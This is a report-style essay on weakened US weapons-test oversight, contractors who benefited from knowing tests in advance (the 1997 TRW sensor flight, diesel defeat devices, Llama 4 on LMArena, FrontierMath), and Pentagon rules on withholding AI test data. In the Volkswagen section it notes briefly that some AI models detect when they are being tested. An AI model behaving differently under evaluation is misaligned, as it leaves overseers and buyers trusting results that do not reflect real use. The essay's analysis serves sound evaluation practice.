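### Does independent testing slow weapons down?

Program managers have complained for decades that the office delays weapons that troops need. Testing does add some delay, since a service has to get its plan approved, book a test range, train a unit to use the weapon, and wait for the report. Congress has sometimes taken the complaint seriously. Responsible Statecraft describes a failed attempt to abolish the office in the defence bill for fiscal 1996, and a failed proposal for fiscal 2015 that would have required it not to impede schedules or raise costs unnecessarily. Defense Daily's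 *Gilmore* reports that the office, then under Michael Gilmore, was the first target when the House Armed Services Committee looked beyond program managers for causes of slow purchasing.

Most of the evidence on weapons does not support the complaint. In 2015 GAO, which had no obvious interest in the outcome, reviewed disputes between the office and the services and found few serious ones and only limited increases in cost and delay. The office's own studies found that the main cause of delay was usually a fault in the weapon rather than the conduct of the test, though the office had an obvious interest in that finding.

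The disagreement is partly about how much delay to attribute to testing. Suppose a three-month test finds that a radar fails in the rain, and the repair takes a year. A program manager may count this as a fifteen-month delay. But without the test, the troops would have received the faulty radar, and the repair would probably have cost more once hundreds of radars were in use. Only the three months are clearly a delay caused by testing, and even those may save time later. The law also allows a service to use weapons from the first small batch before the final report, so delaying full-rate production does not always delay first use.

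The evidence is better for a narrower complaint, that the Pentagon tests in an old-fashioned way. Warren and Norcross cite a December 2025 GAO report, which found that Pentagon policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely left out leading practices such as involving testers early. Testers who first see a weapon late in its development will find faults when fixing them is slowest and most expensive. That is a reason to bring independent testers in sooner, and it isn't obvious how a smaller testing office would help. According to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the Pentagon and the services had not addressed any of the report's thirteen recommendations by August 2026.

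It is less clear how well the older findings apply to AI. A test of several months adds little time if a fighter aircraft takes fifteen years to develop, but a vendor that replaces its AI model every few months might do so before the same test is finished.

### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut its staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. His memo, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), said an internal review had found functions that affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he announced a wider reform of weapons buying, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (Military Times, 2026). In other words,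 the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases to get new weapons to troops sooner.

That can be a sensible trade in wartime, when an imperfect weapon now may save more lives than a good one in five years. But commanders can only weigh the risk if someone tells them what is wrong with the weapon.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, examined the effects of the memo. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense. It had 30 posts by June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. The table uses GAO's figures, which leave out military staff.

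| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not broken down | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The 37 posts that GAO does not break down were probably in two directorates that the Pentagon abolished. According to Military Times, one of the directorates handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The cyber program is almost back to its old size, but land warfare has regained only one of the fifteen posts it lost.

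The office also lost senior staff. Its deputy directors had been members of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, which gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general with the military services. The office replaced them with more junior officials who took on the role in addition to their own jobs. These officials can still object that a test is too easy, but generals may find them easier to ignore.

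The cuts also disrupted access to test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation, manages the Pentagon's central collection of raw test data and supplied the office with analysts. The memo ended that support, and the remaining staff had trouble getting the data for about two months because they depended on the institute's system, even though they had a legal right to the data. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data repository.

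Meanwhile, the number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in each of the four years before the cut. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, others because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to watch them. GAO does not say how many left for each reason, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much of the fall was due to the lack of staff. Even with the shorter list, the office had nearly four programs for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with about two before the cuts.

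The programs most like AI purchases get the least attention from the testing office. The Pentagon has a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", for prototypes and for systems it can field quickly. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list. The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the faster route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

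The action officers also said that they had been given more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both, and that they lacked expertise in some areas, including electronic warfare. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They were not neutral, because many of their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but they were also in the best position to know which checks they no longer had time to do.

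GAO found a risk but did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. Only a year had passed, and many weapons take longer than that to get from a test to the field. Cases could also have gone unnoticed, because the office responsible for finding them had lost most of its staff.

### The reports that left the website

The public learned how major weapons had done in their tests mainly from the office's annual reports. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Amy Henninger, who had become director in March, ordered the removal.

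The Pentagon said it had restricted the reports because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences. It told reporters that only people with a military access card could now read them. Yet on 17 August POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the public website, and it published the links.

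The Pentagon's argument has some merit. Language models are good at collecting details from thousands of pages, and a list of a weapon's faults is useful to an enemy. But foreign intelligence services already had years to download the old reports, so removing them in 2026 would mostly have inconvenienced Americans. The argument is stronger for future reports, although the office can already put sensitive findings in a classified version.

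The removal may also have been illegal. Section 139 requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report with no restrictions on sharing. POGO says the removal appears to violate federal law, and points to another law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain the decision by 26 August. At the end of that month, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that congressional leaders were still demanding answers.

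The Pentagon had restricted the reports before. After the attacks of September 2001 it kept them off its public website, although people could still ask for a printed copy. Tom Christie, who ran the office at the time and wanted the reports back online, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking behind one such decision was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". A plan under the Biden administration to mark the reports as restricted ended after public criticism. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already become much less informative since the Bush and Obama years.

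A buyer of AI has good reason to keep test items secret, but that doesn't mean the results should be secret too. The army could announce that its truck-detection software missed 12% of the trucks in its winter photographs without releasing the photographs. This would weaken the test slightly, because the vendor would learn to work on winter conditions, but Congress and other agencies considering the same software would learn that it has trouble in snow.

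### What Congress has done since

Congress objected to the cuts but has not yet reversed them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration still proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. Congress also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its testing work. Military Times reports that the office missed that deadline and still had not delivered the report in May 2026.

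The bill for fiscal 2027 goes a little further. The June committee version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the director to have enough deputies to supervise the office, all from the Senior Executive Service. That would restore the deputies' rank but not the rest of the staff. According to POGO (2026), the House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but a Senate vote to take up its own version failed.

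The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text dated 8 December 2026, adds "availability of annual reports" to the heading of its section on the deputy directors, presumably in response to the removals in July. It was still a bill then, so neither change was yet law. GAO had asked lawmakers to consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee programs that use the faster purchasing route, but the heading does not mention that route.

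Another section of the December bill provides for a "test and evaluation repository". In the House committee's version, this is a directory of places where the military can test weapons, not the data repository that GAO had raised. It would help a program office find a test range, but it would not give the director's staff their own copy of the test data.

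## What have contractors done when they knew the test in advance?

The law on operational testing can keep a contractor's staff away from a test, but the company may still have seen the test items, or know the conditions in which the tester will use its product or how the tester will calculate the score. Companies have gained from each of these, often without lying to anyone. The best-documented military case is a missile-defence flight in June 1997. It is also the closest to modern AI, because the dispute was about software that classified objects from sensor data.

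### The flight of June 1997

In the 1990s the Pentagon was developing a "kill vehicle", a small craft that would destroy a nuclear warhead in space by ramming it. An attacker can release decoys along with the warhead, and in space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the kill vehicle needs another way to tell them apart. Boeing and Raytheon were competing to build it. Boeing's subcontractor, TRW, wrote the software for distinguishing the warhead from the decoys.

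On 24 June 1997, in Integrated Flight Test 1A, a rocket carried Boeing's infrared sensor past a mock warhead and a group of decoys. The sensor recorded the heat they gave off for a little under a minute. The test did not include an attempt to intercept the warhead. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) lists nine objects: the mock warhead, three lightweight replicas of a warhead, and five balloons. Godfrey, the Air Force physicist who later investigated the case for the Pentagon, counts nine decoys in addition to the warhead in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (2007), but he may have included the vehicle that released them.

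Boeing had set numerical requirements for the sensor, but before the flight it knew of several faults and decided not to judge the sensor by most of those requirements. The cooling system did not reach its intended temperature, and a noisy power supply produced signals that looked like objects. The rate of false alarms was more than 200 times Boeing's limit. The companies nevertheless told the Pentagon in August 1997 that the sensor's performance had been "excellent" and that TRW's software had picked out the mock warhead.

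### How the software chose an object

TRW's software did not learn from thousands of labelled examples, as most modern AI does. It compared what the sensor measured with what engineers had predicted:

1. TRW simulated how each object would look to the sensor, using what it knew about the object, the viewing angle and the timing of the flight. It ran the simulation 1,000 times with slightly different assumptions.
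2. From each run it calculated a few numbers, called features, that described the object's signal. The average and spread of these numbers became the "reference data" for that object.
3. After the flight, a Boeing engineer followed the objects through the recording by hand, because the tracking software was not ready. TRW's software then calculated the same features from the real signals.
4. The software compared the measured features with the reference data and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

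A made-up example with a single feature shows how much the identification depends on the predictions. Suppose the simulations predict a brightness of 10 for the warhead and 14 for a balloon, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1 for each. An object measured at 10.5 is half a standard deviation from the warhead's prediction and three and a half from the balloon's, which favours the warhead by about 400 to 1. But if the real warhead is warmer than the engineers assumed and measures 12.5, the same calculation favours the balloon by about 7 to 1.

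TRW knew which objects would fly, and its software used that knowledge "to the maximum extent available", according to two groups of reviewers that GAO cites. Both groups warned that a defender might not have such knowledge in a real attack. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed, told GAO that warheads and decoys probably do look different in infrared, but that telling them apart depends on predicting the differences accurately.

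TRW also adjusted its predictions after the flight, using the actual cloud cover and sensor temperature. This made the comparison fairer to the software, but a kill vehicle in a real attack would have to choose its target before anyone could correct the predictions.

A larger change is harder to assess. Between an early analysis and the companies' main report, the expected features of several objects changed, in some cases greatly. TRW blamed a faulty module that filled gaps in the signals. The early simulations covered 47 seconds, including a noisy period when the module was used heavily, while the later ones covered only 23. Godfrey found this mostly plausible, although he could not see why the fault would have skewed some predictions in the direction it did. Only rerunning the simulations could have settled the matter, and neither he nor the earlier reviewers did so.

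TRW made a further change after it saw that the software had sharply raised the rank of one decoy near the end of the flight. By December 1997 it had altered the model that generated the reference data, and with the new data the software gave the mock warhead more weight. This was a sensible repair to make before the next flight, but it fitted the predictions to the June recording, so TRW could not use that recording to test whether the repaired software would work on anything else.

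### A third of the signals

In their August reports, the companies did not say that TRW had analysed only about a third of the signals. They disclosed this in writing in April 1998, after the project office and Pentagon investigators asked questions.

TRW and Boeing left out the early part of the recording because the sensor's temperature was changing and it kept losing the objects, which would have made the software start again each time. Boeing said the images at the end were blurred because the sensor was flying past the objects, which would not happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for them. GAO did not accept this or another explanation as a complete account of the missing final seconds. It found that TRW had stopped using the data several seconds before the objects began to leave the sensor's view, and it could not confirm that TRW had used all the unblurred signals.

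Those seconds matter because the decoy was rising in the ranking. Critics believed that up to 11 more seconds were usable and that the software would have chosen the decoy if it had used them all. Air Force researchers who examined the raw recording for Godfrey found about seven usable seconds beyond the 17 that one group of reviewers had analysed. The decoy's probability rose significantly during those seven seconds, but the mock warhead stayed in first place.

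The evidence is against the claim that TRW cut the recording short to hide a wrong answer. But TRW already had the data when it chose which part to use. If the program office had written down before the flight what would count as a usable signal, nobody would have needed to argue about that choice ten years later.

### What the reviewers checked

The project office had little independent knowledge of TRW's work. It had one engineer at Boeing, who could report problems but not give orders, and it relied on Boeing to supervise TRW. Boeing told GAO that it only had to check that TRW's analyses seemed reasonable.

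Two outside groups examined the software. A companion GAO report, also titled *Missile Defense* (2002), describes the 1997 review by one of them, Nichols Research, which already advised the project office. Nichols engineers read TRW's code line by line and ran it on 48 simulated attacks, 13 of them supplied by TRW. The software met Boeing's requirements in 45. But Nichols had given it perfect reference data, so in every case the software already had an exact description of how the warhead and decoys would look. The simulated decoys were also simpler than those on the real flight. Nichols had planned to run the software on the real signals too but did not, citing limited resources.

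A Pentagon investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the program office asked for a second review. The Phase One Engineering Team, an existing advisory group, chose five scientists from government-funded research centres, including two from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The scientists wrote their own version of the main parts of the software and got essentially the same ranking as TRW. But they started from signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, covering the same third of the recording. They also built their reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations.

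The team's work was good evidence that TRW had calculated correctly, but much weaker evidence that the inputs were right. The team called the software fragile because it was unlikely to work well if the objects did not closely match the predictions. GAO concluded that neither group had proved or disproved TRW's claim. GAO did not rerun the analysis either, because it lacked the engineers and computers.

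### What Schwartz alleged and what anyone proved

The outside reviews happened because of Nira Schwartz, an engineer who joined TRW in September 1995. She helped evaluate a planned addition to the software, a mathematical filter that would extract an extra feature from each signal. In February 1996 she told TRW that the filter did not work and demanded that it inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf for fraud and keep a share of any money recovered.

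She made her first complaint 14 months before the flight, so it could not have been about the flight. TRW dropped the filter before the flight. She later also alleged that TRW had misled the Pentagon about its basic software and misreported the flight's results. Nichols and the engineering team both thought the filter could add information about an object, but neither could say whether it would help identify the warhead.

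The Justice Department investigated for almost three years and decided in March 1999 not to join the suit. It relied mainly on the two technical reviews but also considered the views of two Army legal offices, one of which could later tell GAO very little about its reasons. A court dismissed the case in 2003, partly because the Pentagon refused to hand over classified documents, and no court decided whether TRW had committed fraud. Two members of Congress had objected to the Pentagon's refusal in *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (Office of Congressman Howard Berman, 2003). They argued that GAO had examined many of Schwartz's concerns in an unclassified report, so a court could hear at least some of them.

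Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, made broader accusations in a letter to the White House in May 2000, claiming that the companies had tampered with the data and that the sensor could not tell the warhead from the simplest decoys. The FBI found no basis for the tampering claim and described the rest as a scientific dispute. Postol also alleged that someone had removed a half-inflated balloon from the data because it looked too much like a warhead. Godfrey found the balloon in the data. The missing object was a small decoy too faint to follow easily, and the companies' revised report included it.

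GAO found in 2002 that the companies had disclosed the flight's main results and limitations, though they disclosed some of them only in December 1997 and April 1998. Project officials said they had heard about all the problems in August 1997, but neither they nor the companies could produce any record of those conversations. GAO also criticised words such as "excellent", which could mislead readers because nobody had defined them.

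In the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, TRW said that GAO had shown it "acted properly". A Pentagon spokesman said that nobody should expect a first flight to be perfect, and that the program had since dropped Boeing's design in favour of Raytheon's. The article also reported that the system "couldn't distinguish a mock warhead from decoys". GAO had found that nobody independent had checked whether the system could do this, not that it couldn't.

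Subrata Ghoshroy, GAO's technical adviser on the review, told Representative Berman in December 2005 that GAO had suppressed evidence of false statements and manipulated data. Berman had asked whether TRW falsified or covered up results. According to Ghoshroy, GAO's lawyers had the team ask instead whether the companies had disclosed the results. He also doubted that the August 1997 conversations had taken place, and said Lincoln Laboratory had a conflict of interest because TRW's software used ideas the laboratory had helped develop.

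GAO denied the accusations, and Ghoshroy had agreed to the report before it was published, though he said he felt he had little choice. But GAO's own text supports his point about the question. A company can fully disclose an analysis even if that analysis does not support the company's conclusion. GAO therefore told Congress what the Pentagon knew, but left open whether the software worked.

Godfrey's investigation was also narrower than it looked, because it was about whether the two Lincoln Laboratory scientists had committed research misconduct, which requires intent or recklessness. He cleared them, though he thought they should have mentioned the sensor's faults. He also called the claims by the companies and the Pentagon that the flight had demonstrated the software's abilities "overly broad". Godfrey rejected several of Postol's technical claims, so Postol went too far when he said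 in The Tech's *Lincoln Lab Not Guilty of Fraud, DoD Says* (2007) that the investigation "basically verifies every allegation I have made". They agreed that the review had left out important facts, but disagreed about whether that was misconduct.

Ten years of inquiries showed that TRW analysed only part of the data, revised its predictions after the flight, and reported a success that the flight did not fully support. Nobody has shown that TRW intended to deceive, or that its software could have found a warhead among unexpected objects.

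### Known targets in later tests

The June flight also gave the engineers knowledge they could use in the next tests. The engineering team predicted that TRW's software would succeed in the first attempt to hit a target if the objects deployed as expected. One reason was that the sensor had already recorded the proposed targets, and those recordings would be "extremely useful" for building the reference data.

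That attempt went ahead in October 1999 with Raytheon's kill vehicle instead. The original plan was to reuse the nine objects, but the program manager cut them to a mock warhead and one large balloon, and the next two tests used the same pair. Postol alleged that the purpose was to hide the sensor's weakness. Officials said they were following an expert panel, which wanted the program to show that it could hit a simple target before it added decoys, but the panel had recommended no decoys at all.

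Raytheon, which knew what the test would contain, wanted to keep all nine objects. It thought this was less risky because it would not have to revise its software. Boeing and TRW wanted four, partly because more objects meant more chances that one would not behave as predicted. This had happened in June 1997, when one balloon only partly inflated and a replica moved unexpectedly.

The Pentagon's testing office reviewed the missile defense program in August 2000 and made 50 recommendations, 12 of them about telling warheads from decoys. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) reports the office's concern that engineers knew every physical property of the targets with "unrealistic accuracy" before each flight. The targets also carried a radio beacon that helped the defenders track them. The office suggested a "pop quiz", a flight in which the defenders would not know exactly which decoys they would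 face.

The Missile Defense Agency, which ran the program by then, accepted part of this. It planned to stop relying on the beacon and to include a surprise element in four flights that would test its ground radar. But it had scheduled no similar surprise for the kill vehicle, which had to make the final choice, and was not considering any unrehearsed flight tests. It said it would make the targets harder as the system was shown to work.

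There is a good case for using known targets in early development. If a kill vehicle misses an unfamiliar object, engineers cannot easily tell whether the sensor, the software or the prediction was at fault, and known targets let them rule out some of these causes. Program officials also told GAO that the June 1997 flight was not meant to show that the sensor met its requirements or to decide a contract. Godfrey agreed that the flight was an experiment rather than a verification of the system, so he thought TRW could reasonably use it to improve its model as long as it said so.

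The defence holds only while everyone treats the result as experimental. Godfrey records that directors of the missile-defence program said this flight and Raytheon's sensor flight had demonstrated the ability to tell warheads from decoys. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding the system by 2004. The main evidence for that decision came from tests designed for learning, and GAO found that none of the system's components had yet been flight-tested in the form the military would use.

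### Engines that passed in the laboratory

Emissions tests show what can happen when a company knows the test conditions exactly. Regulators publish these tests in detail and reuse them for years so that every manufacturer faces the same one.

In the 1990s American regulators tested truck diesel engines on a laboratory stand by running them through a fixed twenty-minute sequence of speeds and loads. Much of the sequence imitated city driving. The engines had computers that controlled when each cylinder received its fuel. Injecting fuel earlier saves fuel but produces more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Manufacturers programmed the computers to inject fuel earlier when the engine ran steadily, as it would for long stretches on a motorway but rarely did in the test.

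The engines met the limit in the laboratory but produced up to three times as much nitrogen oxide on the motorway. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered this by examining how the engines behaved outside the fixed sequence. In October 1998 seven manufacturers, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, agreed to settlements worth about $1 billion, including $83.4 million in penalties. The government said they had sold 1.3 million such engines over ten years. The companies denied breaking the law. A staff report for the House Commerce Committee, *Asleep at the Wheel* (2000), accused the EPA of missing warning signs for years.

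The settlements led to emissions limits that covered a much wider range of driving. They also required the manufacturers to pay for better ways of measuring emissions on the road, and researchers at West Virginia University used that money to develop a portable system for trucks.

The same university later helped to catch Volkswagen. In 2013 its researchers drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment in the back. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work, expecting to show that diesel cars built for America's strict limits were clean. A BMW mostly was, but on the road a Volkswagen Jetta produced 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers in a California state laboratory.

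Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On laboratory rollers, a car's wheels turn while nobody steers. When the software recognised this pattern, it ran the emissions controls fully, and otherwise it reduced them. Volkswagen put software of this kind in about 11 million cars worldwide. It spent more than a year offering regulators technical explanations for the high emissions on the road, and it recalled cars for a software update that did not fix them. It confessed in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its new models, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

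The truck engines performed badly in conditions that the test left out, so they did not need to detect a test, and the manufacturers could argue that they had complied. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, served only to make the test unrepresentative. Some AI models can now detect when they are being tested, even though nobody programmed them to do so.

### A chatbot made for the leaderboard

A company can also exploit its knowledge of how a test is scored. LMArena, then the best-known public ranking of chatbots, calculated scores from millions of visitors' votes, so it had no fixed answers to leak. A visitor typed a question, two unnamed models replied, and the visitor voted for the better reply.

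In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that it had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta said in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it gave long, cheerful answers full of emojis. The public could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

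Users exposed the difference within days because the two versions wrote so differently. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Meta denied training on test sets, and nobody has shown that it did. Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. Meta had disclosed the substitution, much as TRW eventually disclosed its missing signals, but where few readers would notice it.

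*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, found that LMArena let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before the release. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average, just by luck. To show that luck played a part, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received scores 17 points apart.

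The large companies also saw far more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received less than a third. To measure the benefit, they trained a model on increasing amounts of this data. Its win rate on a related test made from LMArena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

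LMArena disputed some of the figures. It also argued that testing several versions helps companies find the one people really prefer. This is a fair point, because the 27 versions were surely not equally good. But people's preference in a short chat is only a stand-in for usefulness. An agency that chose a chatbot by asking its staff to vote on sample answers could end up with a similar result.

### Test problems that belonged to the company

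In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so they would not end up in training data. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

On the day of that announcement, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known this, and their complaints drew wider attention in January 2025. Epoch then explained that its contract had stopped it from naming OpenAI sooner. OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and had the statements and solutions to most of them. It had verbally agreed with Epoch not to use them for training.

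There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to want the problems, since a company needs hard tests to measure its progress. But even without training on the problems, its staff could have used them to choose between versions of a model or decide what to work on next.

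In response, Epoch began completing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI would still get the questions, because it had to run its models on them. Withholding the solutions makes it much harder to train on them, but a company can still study the kinds of problem involved or work out its own solutions. With only 50 problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so the set could reveal a large advantage from the leaked solutions but not a small one.

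When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%, below the score OpenAI had announced. The gap is weak evidence that knowing the test in advance inflated OpenAI's score, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used much more computing power, and the two scores came from different selections of problems. But the gap does show that a buyer could not have relied on the announced score to predict how the product would perform.

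### Who needed to cheat, and who found out

The table compares the cases by what the company knew, whether it had to deceive anyone to benefit, and how the problem became known.

| Case | What the company knew | Was deceit necessary? | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 sensor flight | Items: how each object should look | No; nobody proved fraud | An engineer's lawsuit and the inquiries that followed |
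| Later missile intercept tests | Items and conditions | No | A review by the Pentagon's testing office |
| Truck engines | Conditions: a fixed laboratory sequence | Disputed; the companies settled | EPA checks outside the sequence |
| Volkswagen | Conditions: the signs of a laboratory test | Yes | University measurements on the road |
| Llama 4 | Scoring: what voters liked | No, but the disclosure was easy to miss | Users comparing two versions |
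| FrontierMath | Items: most problems and solutions | No; no evidence of training on them | Epoch's disclosure and contributors' complaints |

Only Volkswagen clearly had to deceive the tester. So a contract that only forbids cheating would not cover most of these problems, and a fraud investigation may clear the vendor without establishing whether the product works, which is roughly what happened with TRW.

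Secrecy would not have helped in every case either. Epoch could have withheld the FrontierMath solutions from the start, and the missile testers could have kept their choice of decoys secret. But a regulator cannot keep an emissions test secret from an entire industry for decades, and LMArena could not keep its test secret because the public did the voting. In the last two cases, the remedy was to measure the same product in conditions the company had not prepared for.

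The truth came out faster when outsiders could test the product. Anyone could download Llama 4, and the difference was public within days. Finding the Jetta's fault took special equipment and a research grant, but anyone could hire the car. Nobody outside the program could fly the missile sensor again, and much of the evidence was secret, so the argument about it lasted a decade. A government that buys AI for classified work is in a similar position, because journalists, academics and rival companies will not be able to test the system.

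The government had almost everything it needed to check TRW's claim at the time. Nichols had a working copy of the software and the raw signals from the flight. Its engineers told GAO they could have finished the analysis within two weeks of receiving the remaining information. Ghoshroy recalled an estimate of no more than $50,000 for the work, compared with about $100 million for the flight. According to Ghoshroy, the project's deputy manager declined to order the analysis but said GAO could pay for it, and GAO did not.

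## What do current rules make the buyer keep from the vendor?

American law requires independent operational testing of major weapons, but it does not require testers to withhold any data from the vendor. A Pentagon manual from December 2024 requires testers to keep one set of test data from the developer, but it does not cover generative AI. A White House memorandum from April 2025, which covers most civilian purchases, only recommends that agencies prevent vendors from accessing their test data. Some important purchases fall under neither document.

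### The Pentagon's four kinds of data

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the Pentagon's testing office, sets out how the military runs operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies to all the Pentagon's standard purchasing routes, including the faster one for prototypes, and to unusual programs such as missile defence. It divides data into four kinds.

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
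|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can and cannot do | Yes, developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Measuring how the model performs in operation | No |

The manual's reason for sharing a test set with the vendor is that both sides should evaluate the model consistently. If the vendor reports 90% and the tester gets 84% on the same photographs, they know something differs in how they installed or scored the software. The shared set is useful for developmental testing, but it can't show how the software handles photographs the vendor has never seen.

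The independent test set serves that purpose. Under the manual, it should represent real operations, draw on existing military planning scenarios, allow for faulty inputs, and grow over time. It should include both examples like those in the training data and new kinds, and may contain real data, synthetic data or both. The army with the truck software could use its 10,000 photographs from the home range for the first three sets, but it would need others for the independent test set, such as some of its 600 from the region where it expects to operate.

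The manual divides the work of guarding this data between several people:

1. The program manager, together with the test organisations, appoints a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test datasets.
2. The service's test agency and the trusted agent choose the data for the operational test, making sure that it includes data the vendor did not use for training.
3. They withhold that data and reserve it for the test.
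4. The program manager makes sure that the testers can see the vendor's training data and the model's technical specifications.

The last step matters because testers cannot check for overlap unless they know what the model has trained on. It also has to begin early. Under the manual, testers work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to the vendor's training and validation data, its models and its training methods. A buyer that leaves this access out of the contract may have to pay for it later, or may not get it at all.

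The manual does not define "trusted agent" or require the agent to be independent of the program office. The testers have a say in the appointment, but a program manager could still propose a colleague from the same office. The duty to withhold is also ambiguous, because it refers to "test datasets", which is also the manual's name for the set that developers share. The only sensible reading is that the duty covers the independent set, but a vendor could argue otherwise.

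### What counts as a different photograph?

The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three sets. An instance normally means a single item, such as one photograph, so the rule excludes exact copies but not near-copies.

Suppose a drone films a road for ten minutes at 30 frames a second. The army sends the vendor the even-numbered frames and keeps the odd-numbered ones for the test. This split follows the rule because no frame is in both sets. But the drone took each test frame within a thirtieth of a second of a training frame, and a truck driving at 60 km/h moves only about half a metre in that time, so the vendor has in effect seen the whole test.

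Near-copies like these can raise a score almost as much as leaked photographs do, but the tester could truthfully report that the two sets shared no photographs.

Other parts of the manual would help a careful tester notice this. Test plans must describe how the training and validation data relate to the test data, including differences in where the data came from. The manual also suggests measuring how similar the test and training sets are, but only as an example of how to judge whether a test is adequate, and it sets no limit on how similar they can be.

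### The missing chapter on generative AI

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because testing methods are most mature there. It does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and generative AI produces new text, images or other content. The testing office promised to update the manual when testing methods for these other types matured.

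The testing office could have required a withheld test set for generative AI and left the scoring method open. There was a reasonable case in 2024 for not requiring one, because a request for a supply plan may have several good answers, unlike the question of whether a photograph shows a truck, and testers have to decide how to score them. But that difficulty affects how testers grade answers more than whether they keep the questions secret. Schools keep essay questions secret even though two examiners may mark the same essay differently.

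The boundary is also slightly unclear, because test plans under the manual must account for "hallucinations", which are mainly a fault of generative AI. The glossary defines them as nonsensical content or content unfaithful to its source.

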